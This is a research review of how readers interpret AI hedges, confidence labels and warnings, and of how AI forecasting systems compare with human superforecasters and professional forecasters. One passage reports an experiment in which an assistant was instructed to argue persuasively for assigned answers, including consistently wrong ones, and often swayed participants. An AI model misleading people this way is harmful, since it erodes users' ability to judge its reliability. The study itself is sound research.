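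At the end of the study, Kim and colleagues asked the 186 people who had seen hedges to say when and why they thought the AI expressed uncertainty. More than half thought it could not answer that particular question, for example because it had found nothing or had found conflicting answers. A few suspected that it was avoiding liability or trying to seem human. People who had read "I'm not sure" were more likely to blame the AI's own limits (21%, against 7% for "It's not clear"). People who had read "It's not clear" more often pointed to conflicting information or a hard question (52% against 41%). If an AI has no access to the result of last night's match, "It's not clear who won" could therefore suggest that reports disagree, even though the result is publicly known.

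### Plain statements and early mistakes

Readers also tend to rely on replies that give no indication of certainty. In the first test in *Relying on the Unreliable*, 25 people saw the opening words of replies to 106 questions about capital cities and chose whether to rely on each reply or look up the answer later. They relied on both plain statements such as "The answer is…" and confident openings such as "I'm certain it's…" nearly 90% of the time, but on doubtful openings only about 10% of the time.

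Readers seem to take the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence, so a model that answers "They won 2–0" from an old match report can mislead them even if it doesn't say "I'm certain."

In further tests, participants saw the full reply and learned after each of 50 rounds whether it was right. Half the replies were wrong. In one group, right answers were always worded confidently and wrong ones doubtfully, and participants made the right choice 97% of the time. Two other groups saw five replies whose wording didn't match their correctness in the first 20 rounds, and none in the last 30.

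| Fault in the first 20 rounds | Right choices in those rounds | Right choices in the 30 rounds after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five wrong answers in confident words | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers in doubtful words | 66% | 98% |

People recovered fully after the AI was wrongly doubtful, but not after it was wrongly confident. After confident errors, they also relied slightly more often on doubtful replies (9% of the time, compared with 3% in the first test), as if they had stopped believing the wording in general. That increase is too small to explain most of the lost accuracy, so they presumably also relied less on confident replies that were correct.

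The study describes participants as over-reliant in the early rounds, because they relied on 81% of confident replies when only 66% were right. But under the game's scoring (one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong one, zero for looking it up), people who could not tell which confident replies were right should have relied on all of them. The evidence of lasting harm is stronger than the evidence of over-reliance, but it comes from 25 people per group. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones, which may also have excluded some people who had honestly misread the wording.

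### What readers think the model knows

A model's word probabilities can separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but users normally see only its text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much of that information reaches users in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; journal version 2025). Each of 301 people saw a model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. One set of experiments used the models' ordinary explanations. The table shows how well the models' word probabilities and people's estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUC (0.5 is chance).

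| Model and questions | Word probabilities | Readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance. They were also worse calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated how many answers were right. Part of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked them to cover the full range of model confidence, so the models got only 50–63% right. Readers who expected the accuracy they knew from everyday use would look overconfident.

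In a second set of experiments, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. Readers' estimates rose with each step in stated confidence. They were also higher for long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than for short ones, and lowest for bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text did not help readers spot errors (their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). A guess about last night's match may therefore seem more reliable when it comes with three paragraphs on both teams' form than when it is given in one line.

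Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's word probabilities. They reanalyzed the estimates they had already collected, keeping only those where the wording happened to match. In these cases, readers were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, theirs was right 33% of the time and the model's 39%. They had learned which answers were doubtful but did not know better ones. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, which probably explains why hedges improved their accuracy. An uncertainty statement about last night's match could be just as useful, because the score is easy to find.

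### Labels, percentages and coloured words

More recent experiments have tested uncertainty indicators that a company could add to a chatbot's screen. Warren and colleagues first surveyed 1,000 American AI users in May 2025. Of these users, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health questions, and 59% thought so for everyday questions such as recipes and trip planning.

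Almost 95% of respondents reported checking AI answers at least sometimes, though not always. The most common method was looking for more information online, and one of the least common was asking the chatbot how confident it was.

Users' self-reports probably overstate how often they check an AI system's answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants reported using the linked sources for 64–72% of answers but opened a link for only 31–35%. Some seem to have counted reading a link's title as using the source.

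In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or a drug dose. Half the answers were wrong. For example, one advised watering a snake plant every day. Some screenshots had no indicator, some had source icons, and the rest showed high or low confidence through a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about how far the sources agreed.

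On a scale from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"), participants rated answers with a high-confidence indicator 3.77 and answers with a low-confidence indicator 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Even with a low-confidence indicator, people on average considered the answer more accurate than not, although 30% confidence means that the answer is probably wrong. Participants also rated right answers only 0.15 points above wrong ones.

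The design may have kept the effects small, because participants made no decision that depended on the answer and saw one screenshot with nothing to compare it to. The study measured participants' impressions, not whether they checked the answer.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, did record checking. Their 192 participants answered eight medical questions, with links and a search panel available, and the AI was again wrong on half of them. Everyone saw the same AI answers, but the display of uncertainty differed between four groups of 48:

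- no uncertainty information
- a bar showing one score for the whole answer
- a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

| Display | Gave the AI's answer | Opened a link | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67% | 56% | 4.25 | 66% |
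| Whole answer | 66% | No significant change | 4.09 | 62% |
| Arguments | 67% | 32% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Words | 73% | No significant change | 4.16 | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and two had unwanted effects. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. One possible reason is that most words in an answer are easy to predict and stay pale, so the answer looks mostly reliable. In "They won 3–1", a model without live data might have assigned a low probability to the digits but not to "won", and a reader could conclude that only the score was in doubt.

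A diagram of arguments led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, although it also made them less sure of their own answers. One participant didn't check because the AI seemed to "summarize all key information". The diagram may have felt to people like a check in itself, much as some people take a confidence score to mean the system has already verified its answer.

These results don't show the effect of finer detail alone, because the displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers obtained the scores. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that overconfident scores may explain why accuracy didn't improve. If scores are as high for wrong answers as for right ones, displaying them can't direct people to the errors.

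### General warnings

Most chatbots also display a permanent disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 Americans either that line or a series of cards about the risks of using AI for health information. The cards gave examples of bad answers. Some versions focused on health risks, and some explained how language models produce such errors. Everyone then read the same five sample conversations about health.

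The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a medium-sized effect. Cards about health risks lowered it more than general ones. Explaining how the errors arise made no significant difference. The cards also made people less likely to prefer AI over a search engine for medical questions, but not for companionship.

The researchers expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to use AI. Confidence stayed about the same, at 3.97 without the cards and 3.85 with them. In the group without cards, the people who understood language models least were the most confident, so a drop in their confidence could be an improvement. The study did not test whether anyone's decisions got better.

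A simpler reason not to expect much from a general warning is that it is the same on every answer, so readers can't use it to tell good answers from bad ones. Someone who has read it may check everything or nothing, but the warning won't help them see that a reply about last night's match needs more checking than one about the offside rule.

### Why the effects range from huge to tiny

Confident and doubtful wording produced results about 80 percentage points apart in *Relying on the Unreliable* and almost no difference in Warren and colleagues' experiment. The studies used different measures, so the figures are not directly comparable, but differences in design explain much of the contrast.

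| Study | Main comparison | Result | What else participants could use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Relying on the Unreliable* | Confident or doubtful opening | Relied on about 90% or 10% | Nothing, since the answer itself was hidden |
| Kim and colleagues | No hedges, or "I'm not sure" on half the answers | Gave the AI's answer 81% or 75% of the time | A full answer, links and web search |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | No score, or one for the whole answer | Gave the AI's answer 67% or 66% of the time | A full answer, links and web search |
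| Warren and colleagues | High or low confidence | Rated accuracy 3.77 or 3.62 out of 5 | A full answer |

A hedge's wording influences people most when they have little else to go on. In a full answer, the details, reasons and confident tone reduce that influence.

How people respond to stated uncertainty also depends on whether they can compare it with other levels of confidence. Each participant in *Relying on the Unreliable* saw confident, plain and doubtful openings many times, and could easily work out that the study was about the wording. Warren and colleagues' participants each saw only one label and may have had little idea whether 85% was high for that chatbot.

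Results also depend on what a study measures. When people must choose between relying on the AI and looking something up, a modest change in belief can completely change their answer. Agreement with the AI can't fall far if people have no alternative answer, which may be why it stayed so high among Steyvers and colleagues' participants even though the wording clearly changed their estimates.

A chatbot user who asks about last night's match falls between these cases. The reply is usually complete and fluent, as in Warren and colleagues' screenshots, but the user may know nothing about the result and so have little except the wording to judge it by. It seems reasonable to guess that the effect would be closer to the one Kim and colleagues found.

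### Other languages

Nearly all of this evidence comes from English speakers in the United States. Both Kim and colleagues and *Relying on the Unreliable* list this as a limitation, because languages differ in how often people hedge and why. The 2025 study *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* compared five languages and found that people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. One reason may be politeness, since people who expect polite hedges are less likely to read them as doubt. A word-for-word translation of "I'm not sure, but I think they won" may therefore not convey the same doubt.

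### From known answers to inaccessible information

A well-informed AI could have answered every question in these experiments. The studies differ in what participants could do about a doubtful reply, which affects how well the results transfer to questions about information the AI cannot access.

| Study | Questions | Where participants could find a better answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues; Villavicencio and colleagues | Medical facts | Links and web search |
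| *Relying on the Unreliable* | Capital cities | Nowhere during the task |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Exam and trivia questions | Only their own knowledge |
| Warren and colleagues | Plant care, physics, a drug dose | Nowhere, until the researchers revealed the answer |

The study of risk cards is missing from the table because its participants had no questions to answer.

The finding about plain statements probably transfers best, because readers respond to the wording they see. "They won 2–0" looks the same whether the model looked up the score, remembered an older match or made it up.

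Saying "I'm not sure" should also help when someone asks an AI about last night's match, as long as the hedge leads people to look up the score. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants in the "I'm not sure" group reported doing their own search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A sports result is easier to find than an obscure medical fact, so a hedge might have a larger effect there. But many participants took the hedge to mean that the AI had looked and found nothing clear. Someone who reads a hedge about a football score that way might not search, assuming the AI has already tried.

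A forecast of rain tomorrow is a harder case because there is no correct answer yet for people to accept or reject. Researchers would have to judge whether people used the probability sensibly, for example when deciding whether to take an umbrella.

The gains from matching an AI's wording to the probabilities it assigns to words transfer least well to information the AI cannot access. For a game played after its training cutoff, a model can at best distinguish a strong favourite from a weak one, so wording that reflects its probabilities could not show readers which predictions had already proved wrong.

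### When the right answer comes out

After collecting the first ratings, Warren and colleagues told participants whether the chatbot had been right. The type of indicator then no longer affected trust, which depended mainly on whether the answer was correct. Among participants who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one.

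Confidence had a small further effect. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence indicators and 0.41 after low-confidence ones, and the size of the difference depended on whether the answer was right. Warren and colleagues conclude that people judge confident errors especially harshly. They may be right, but high-confidence indicators had also made people trust the chatbot more to begin with, so part of the larger fall may just be the loss of that extra trust.

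People need to find out about errors before they can adjust to them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, facts and logic. They then discussed five of them with the assistant, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

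Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Participants without that feedback did not favor the reliable assistant. They followed the consistently right assistant 38% of the time and the consistently wrong one 48%.

Even feedback offered limited protection. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded participants in 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. On the fifth question, which the participant had been unsure about, it persuaded them 61% of the time. The students knew that it was often wrong. They rated how often it made incorrect statements at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for the reliable assistant.

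The assistant was instructed to be as persuasive as possible and didn't express calibrated uncertainty, so these rates can't be used to predict how people treat an ordinary "probably". The finding that people need feedback applies more generally, and Jones and colleagues point out that real users often get feedback late or never.

Football results are easy to check, but users have to choose to look. A fan who believes "they probably won" and doesn't check the score learns nothing about the assistant's record, while a suspicious fan who checks every time learns a great deal, so the people who most need to discover the assistant's errors are the least likely to do so. With a forecast of rain for tomorrow, anyone who goes outside gets feedback, whether or not they trusted the forecast.

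### Judging "70%" by one outcome

In all these experiments, an answer was simply right or wrong. A single dry day can't show that a 70% chance of rain in Lisbon was wrong, but some people will still call it wrong. If a perfectly calibrated assistant predicts the results of five unrelated matches with 70% confidence in each, there is an 83% chance that at least one prediction fails.

None of these experiments measured how common this mistake is. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, one participant expected to be "very mad" and probably to stop using AI after a confident answer turned out wrong, which suggests how strong the reaction could be. About one in seven answers given with a calibrated "85%" will be wrong, so that person would probably soon stop using even a perfectly calibrated system.

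A single failure is still some evidence, and we can calculate how much. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that an assistant is calibrated or that its predictions come true only half the time, whatever number it gives. If the assistant states a probability *p* and the event doesn't happen, the odds that it is the bad kind change by a factor of

$$\frac{0.5}{1-p}$$

| Stated probability | Factor | Chance that the assistant is the bad kind, after one failure |
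| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.71 | 42% |
| 70% | 1.67 | 63% |
| 85% | 3.33 | 77% |
| 95% | 10 | 91% |

One dry day after a 70% forecast of rain should make the user only slightly more suspicious of the assistant. A dry day after a 95% forecast is a good reason to doubt the assistant, so it is reasonable to judge confident errors more harshly. After a 30% forecast, a dry day was the more likely outcome, and it should slightly improve the user's opinion of the assistant.

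Clearing a good assistant of suspicion takes much longer. If it really is calibrated at 70%, each forecast shifts the logarithm of the odds in its favour by an average of

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5}\approx 0.082$$

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires a total log-odds (natural log) of about 3.0, or roughly 36 forecasts, and few users will keep a record of that many.

The same arithmetic applies to "There is a 70% chance that they won". A fan who calls the 70% wrong because the team lost is mistaken, since it may have been a fair estimate from the team's record. The fan has a better complaint if the assistant never mentioned that it hadn't seen the result, and that complaint would be just as valid if the team had won.

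## How accurate and calibrated human and AI forecasters are

The best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people when judged over many events. These systems search for current information and often combine several models, so their results do not apply to an assistant that answers without live data.

### Future events and past events

In a live test, forecasters give their probabilities before anyone knows the outcomes, and the organisers score them afterwards. The answers can't leak because they don't exist yet, but the results can take months. In a backtest, the researcher asks a model to forecast past events from after its training cutoff as if they were still open, and gets results the same day.

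*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) points out that answers can leak into a backtest because a model's stated cutoff date may be wrong or later rounds of training may add newer facts. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't prevent this, as the earlier comparison of Metaculus questions from before and after models' cutoffs showed. If the model can search, faulty dates in the search engine's index can also let through articles written after the event.

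When an AI system's lead over human forecasters is small, a few leaked answers can account for it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches for news and combines forecasts from several AI agents. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own research and about 80 outside sources, reports that the system had a Brier score of 0.108 on ForecastBench questions whose answers were already known, against 0.111 for superforecasters, who are people selected for a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. If the system had found the answers to 2.7% of the questions, and so scored zero on them, its score on the rest would have been 0.111, the same as the superforecasters' score. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. The share of affected questions could be higher, because a forecast can draw on many results and one leaked article may be enough to reveal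 the answer.

The same review describes a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions in which a language model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952, where lower is better. The researchers applied a statistical correction to the model's forecasts but not to the crowd's, and without it the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Another researcher informally checked the result on different questions and did not reproduce it.

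In early studies, people mostly forecast better than AI models. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) reports that in 2023 single models without search did little better than chance. In 2024, a system with search approached the human crowd's calibration, and a combination of 12 models rivalled a crowd on 31 questions, too few for a firm conclusion. In Karger and colleagues' first live comparison that year, superforecasters clearly beat the best model, and leading models only about matched members of the public.

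### ForecastBench

ForecastBench began with that comparison, and the Forecasting Research Institute still runs it. It releases 500 questions every two weeks, split evenly between the two kinds.

| Kind | Where the questions come from | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset | Software generates them from records such as share prices, inflation and armed conflict | Will expected US inflation be higher in a year than it is now? |
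| Market | Forecasting sites and betting markets, including Metaculus and Polymarket | Will a human set foot on Mars by 2030? |

The superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, while new AI systems keep arriving and answer newer questions. An ordinary Brier score would favour whoever got the easier set. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe the solution, which is to subtract an estimate of each question's difficulty:

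$$\text{adjusted score}=\text{average of}\ \bigl[(p-o)^2-\text{difficulty}\bigr]$$

The difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of a dataset question by treating each error as the sum of a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question. Doing badly on questions that everyone finds hard therefore does little to worsen a forecaster's score.

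Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the adjusted scores for market questions. Of the market questions the superforecasters answered, 57 had resolved. On those, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, and the difference, −0.0173, is their adjusted score. The best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, scored −0.0220 on other questions. Comparing the two adjusted scores assumes that the market was an equally good benchmark in both periods. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by the same margin now takes more skill.

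In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Its adjusted Brier score, converted back to the usual scale, was 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028.

In July 2026, sooner than the central estimate, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. A test comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate,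 there would be a 41% chance of seeing a gap at least this large in the tested direction. Researchers usually call a gap significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16.

Cassi's system also became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, AI had matched them in May, and 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard by July. Dataset questions suit language models because answering them well depends on looking up a lot of data and working out how often things usually happen.

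The institute cautions that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. It adds that rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the margins of error overlap so much that the results fit humans and AI being equally accurate better than they fit an AI lead.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Alexander (2026) talked to people at the institute before writing *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on November 19, and still relied on the July finding.

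### Objections to the parity finding

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects most strongly to the human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest here, but the complaint is reasonable. The 2024 participants worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their estimates as news arrives. The research project that Good Judgment grew out of found that teams did better than individuals. People can also now use AI to help them forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, already an old model, made human forecasts 24–28% more accurate.

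Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test judgement about novel events. One such question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. A forecaster can approach this with sports statistics, much as they would approach a dataset question.

Another objection is that a high score on ForecastBench's market questions may show only that the market is good at forecasting. Systems on the main leaderboard receive each of these questions with the market price from about ten days before the deadline, and some copy it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the supplied prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

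Dominus tested 527 entries against the market and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each did significantly better before the correction. The superforecasters had also seen the price on every market question, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right". The supplied prices therefore don't explain how an AI system matched them. Because both had the prices, their market scores measure only what they added to the price, a much smaller contribution than a forecast made from scratch.

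Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* backtest on US interest rate decisions in which an AI system did as well as the market but, by its own account, relied heavily on market trackers. Before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but this is weak evidence that the superforecasters had better judgement than the market, because a forecast of 92% would have had a squared error of only 0.0064.

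Parity also extends only to the kinds of question researchers have tested. About a year before Alexander's article, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these. Both people and AI have done badly at forecasting AI itself. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which it has since done.

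### FutureEval

In Metaculus' FutureEval tournaments, professional forecasters ("Pros") and AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions in the same season, so the human baseline stays current. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the season from January to April 2026. Ten Pros, chosen for their records on the site, had three days for each of 99 questions and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes without seeing what the Pros had written. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so a bot could not get into the team through luck on the questions used for the comparison.

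The organisers combined each side's forecasts, mostly by taking the median, and compared the probabilities that the two teams had given to what actually happened:

$$\text{score}=100\ln\frac{\text{bot team's probability}}{\text{Pro team's probability}}$$

A negative average means the Pros did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the whole series. The third column converts each average into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that the Pros had put at 70%. This conversion is rough because some questions asked for a number or offered several options.

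| Season | Average score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 70% | Were the Pros significantly ahead? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 63% | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64% | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 59% | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 57% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% | No |

The bots showed no clear progress against the Pros over the first four tournaments. Nearly all of their improvement came between mid-2025 and early 2026. In summer 2026, the Pros were ahead by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935.

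Individual Pros still tended to beat individual bots. If everyone had competed alone in summer 2026, Pros would have taken the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. Combining bots helps up to a point. A team of the ten best bots nearly matched the Pros, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Bots have done better still in the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition open to both people and bots. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots ranked first, fourth and fifth on August 20, while the summer season was still running. De Neufville works with a company that builds such bots, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

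### Why a tiny difference does not prove equality

The p-value of 0.935 means that if Pros and bots were equally good, luck would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 93.5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that they are equally good. The result is unsurprising if the teams are equal, but it could be just as unsurprising if one is somewhat better.

Under a standard test, the p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points for the summer average, so the 95% interval is roughly −6.6 to +6.1. This means that where the Pros gave the actual outcome 70%, the bots' equivalent could be anywhere from 66% to 74%.

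In spring the average was further from zero, but the interval was narrower, from −4.87 to +2.37. Suppose the organisers had decided in advance that a difference of less than 5 points doesn't matter. The spring result would then have supported the view that the teams were practically equal, because the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero. The summer result would not, despite its smaller gap and much higher p-value. (The two p-values are also not directly comparable. The 0.247 that Metaculus reports for spring comes from a one-sided test, and the two-sided figure would be about 0.49.)

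If scores vary as much as they did in spring, narrowing the interval to 1 point on either side would take nearly 1,300 questions, about 13 times as many as the teams answered. Metaculus warns against reading the spring result as a tie.

The change since 2025 is much clearer than the current ranking. The interval for the second quarter of 2025 ran from −28.63 to −11.41, which doesn't overlap with the spring 2026 interval. The change is too large to be due to chance alone, though some of it could come from differences in the questions.

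### Accurate and calibrated are different achievements

ForecastBench and FutureEval rank forecasters by scores that combine calibration with discrimination, so the parity results don't show that events an AI system gives a 70% chance happen as often as events a superforecaster gives a 70% chance.

Lukas Nel's KalshiBench (2025) measured AI models' calibration on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market. According to Li and colleagues' summary, leading models were systematically overconfident, and most scored worse than they would have by forecasting the overall rate of yes outcomes for every question. KalshiBench's comparison figures for humans come from other questions, and calibration errors depend on the questions as well as the forecaster, so the figures can't show that people would have been better calibrated on these 300.

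A model can do worse than a constant forecast even if its forecasts contain useful information. Suppose half of all events happen, and a model assigns a 90% probability to half of the events and 10% to the rest, but the true frequencies are 65% and 35%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.29, while a constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25. Changing the model's forecasts to 65% and 35% would lower its score to about 0.23, because the model separates more likely events from less likely ones but its probabilities are too extreme.

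Forecasting systems often include a correction of this kind. The usual method is Platt scaling, which adjusts the odds of every forecast by a formula fitted to past results:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b$$

Here $p$ is the original probability and $q$ is the corrected one. The slope $a$ determines the direction of the correction, as these examples with $b=0$ show.

| Slope | 70% becomes | 95% becomes | Fault it corrects |
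| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 60% | 81% | Overconfidence |
| 1 | 70% | 95% | None |
| 1.5 | 78% | 99% | Underconfidence |

*AIA Forecaster* uses Platt scaling as its final step, which can correct either overconfidence or underconfidence. Underconfidence is the more likely fault here because the system combines forecasts from several agents, and combined forecasts tend to be underconfident. Suppose two agents start from even odds, find separate pieces of evidence and each correctly arrive at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Together, the evidence justifies odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 80%. The gap is usually smaller in practice because real agents share much of their evidence. KalshiBench found the opposite fault, overconfidence, in individual models.

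A single system can be underconfident in its mid-range forecasts and overconfident in its extreme ones. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 38% of the prize-winning bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament limited how close their forecasts could get to 0% or 100%, and that winners with such limits tended to score higher. Under a logarithmic score like FutureEval's, moving from 95% to 99% gains 4 points if the event happens and loses 161 if it doesn't, so the move improves a forecaster's average score only if those forecasts are wrong less than 2.5% of the time.

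Whichever way a system errs, no correction of this kind can supply missing information, but search can.

### What search adds

ForecastBench has two leaderboards. The Baseline leaderboard covers models without tools, and the Tournament leaderboard allows search and any other improvement, including market prices, extra training and help from other models. The gap between the leaderboards therefore does not isolate the effect of search.

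Dominus found a cleaner comparison in ForecastBench's data. The organisers run their own models twice on the same market questions, once with the market price and once without. The results below use an index equal to 100 × (1 − √(adjusted Brier score)). Always saying 50% scores about 50, and perfect forecasts score 100.

| Forecast | Typical index |
| --- | --- |
| Models without the price | 51.5 |
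| Models with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, copied unchanged | 70.9 |

Without the market price, the models scored barely better than someone who answered "50%" every time. Giving them a ten-day-old price closed most of the gap between that score and the superforecasters' 75.6, and they would have scored even higher by copying the price. Many of these models are old, so the newest ones would probably score higher without the price. A price is also unusually useful to look up, because it already combines what many traders know.

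*AIA Forecaster* calls search arguably the most important part of good forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that removing search in a live test made the system's Brier score 3.6 times worse. The system scored 0.100 on 64 live markets. If the comparison refers to those markets, it scored about 0.36 without search, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%. A forecaster can score that badly only by being confidently wrong. One possible cause is the system's final correction, a formula that makes forecasts more extreme, even when they are uninformed guesses. With only 64 markets, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

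FutureEval found a much weaker effect in spring 2026. Metaculus ran 11 bots that all used DeepSeek-R1 but did their research in different ways, or did none. The bot that used the news service AskNews did better than the one without research, but their margins of error overlapped. DeepSeek-R1 was an old model by then and may have made poor use of the news. Every question also came with background information, so even the bot without research had some of what a search would find.

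### Forecasting from memory

Li and colleagues gave four Claude models and two Qwen models 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, without search, prices or background. About half the questions had resolved by the end of 2024, and the rest resolved on or after June 30, 2025. The table shows Brier scores on the later group. Always forecasting the overall share of "yes" outcomes would score about 0.216 on that group.

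| Model | Brier score | Improvement on the constant forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.006 (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.018 (worse) |

The Claude models removed only 11–15% of the constant forecast's error. This comparison slightly understates their skill, because the constant forecast uses the true share of "yes" outcomes, which nobody knew in advance. The models do better against a constant 50% forecast, which scores 0.25, but much of that gain comes from generally forecasting below 50%, since most such questions resolve "no".

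Three of the four Claude models could have had some outcomes of the later questions in their training data, although the study calls these questions "post-cutoff". Their listed training cutoffs are July 2025 for Sonnet 4.5, August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6, all after the June dividing line. Only Opus 4.1, with a listed cutoff of March 2025, was clearly forecasting, and it had the best score of all. So leaked answers probably don't explain the models' small advantage.

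The models did no better on the earlier questions, even though their training data covered those dates. On the Metaculus questions described earlier, by contrast, scores were far better before the cutoff. One possible reason is that many Polymarket questions are obscure, so a model may never have learned their outcomes. Li and colleagues found some support for this when they sorted questions by the amount bet on them. Heavily traded questions tended to be easier than lightly traded ones before the dividing line and harder after it, as one would expect if models remembered the outcomes of prominent events.

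Murphy's split of the Brier score shows how the forecasts changed. These are the figures for Claude Opus.

| Part of the score | Resolved by the end of 2024 | Resolved from June 30, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty (depends only on the outcomes) | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

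On the later events, the model was better calibrated but worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't. Its total score improved only because its calibration was better and the outcomes were more lopsided. Perfect calibration would lower the later score by just 0.012, to 0.181, and the remaining error comes from information the model lacks.

### What this means for an assistant without live data

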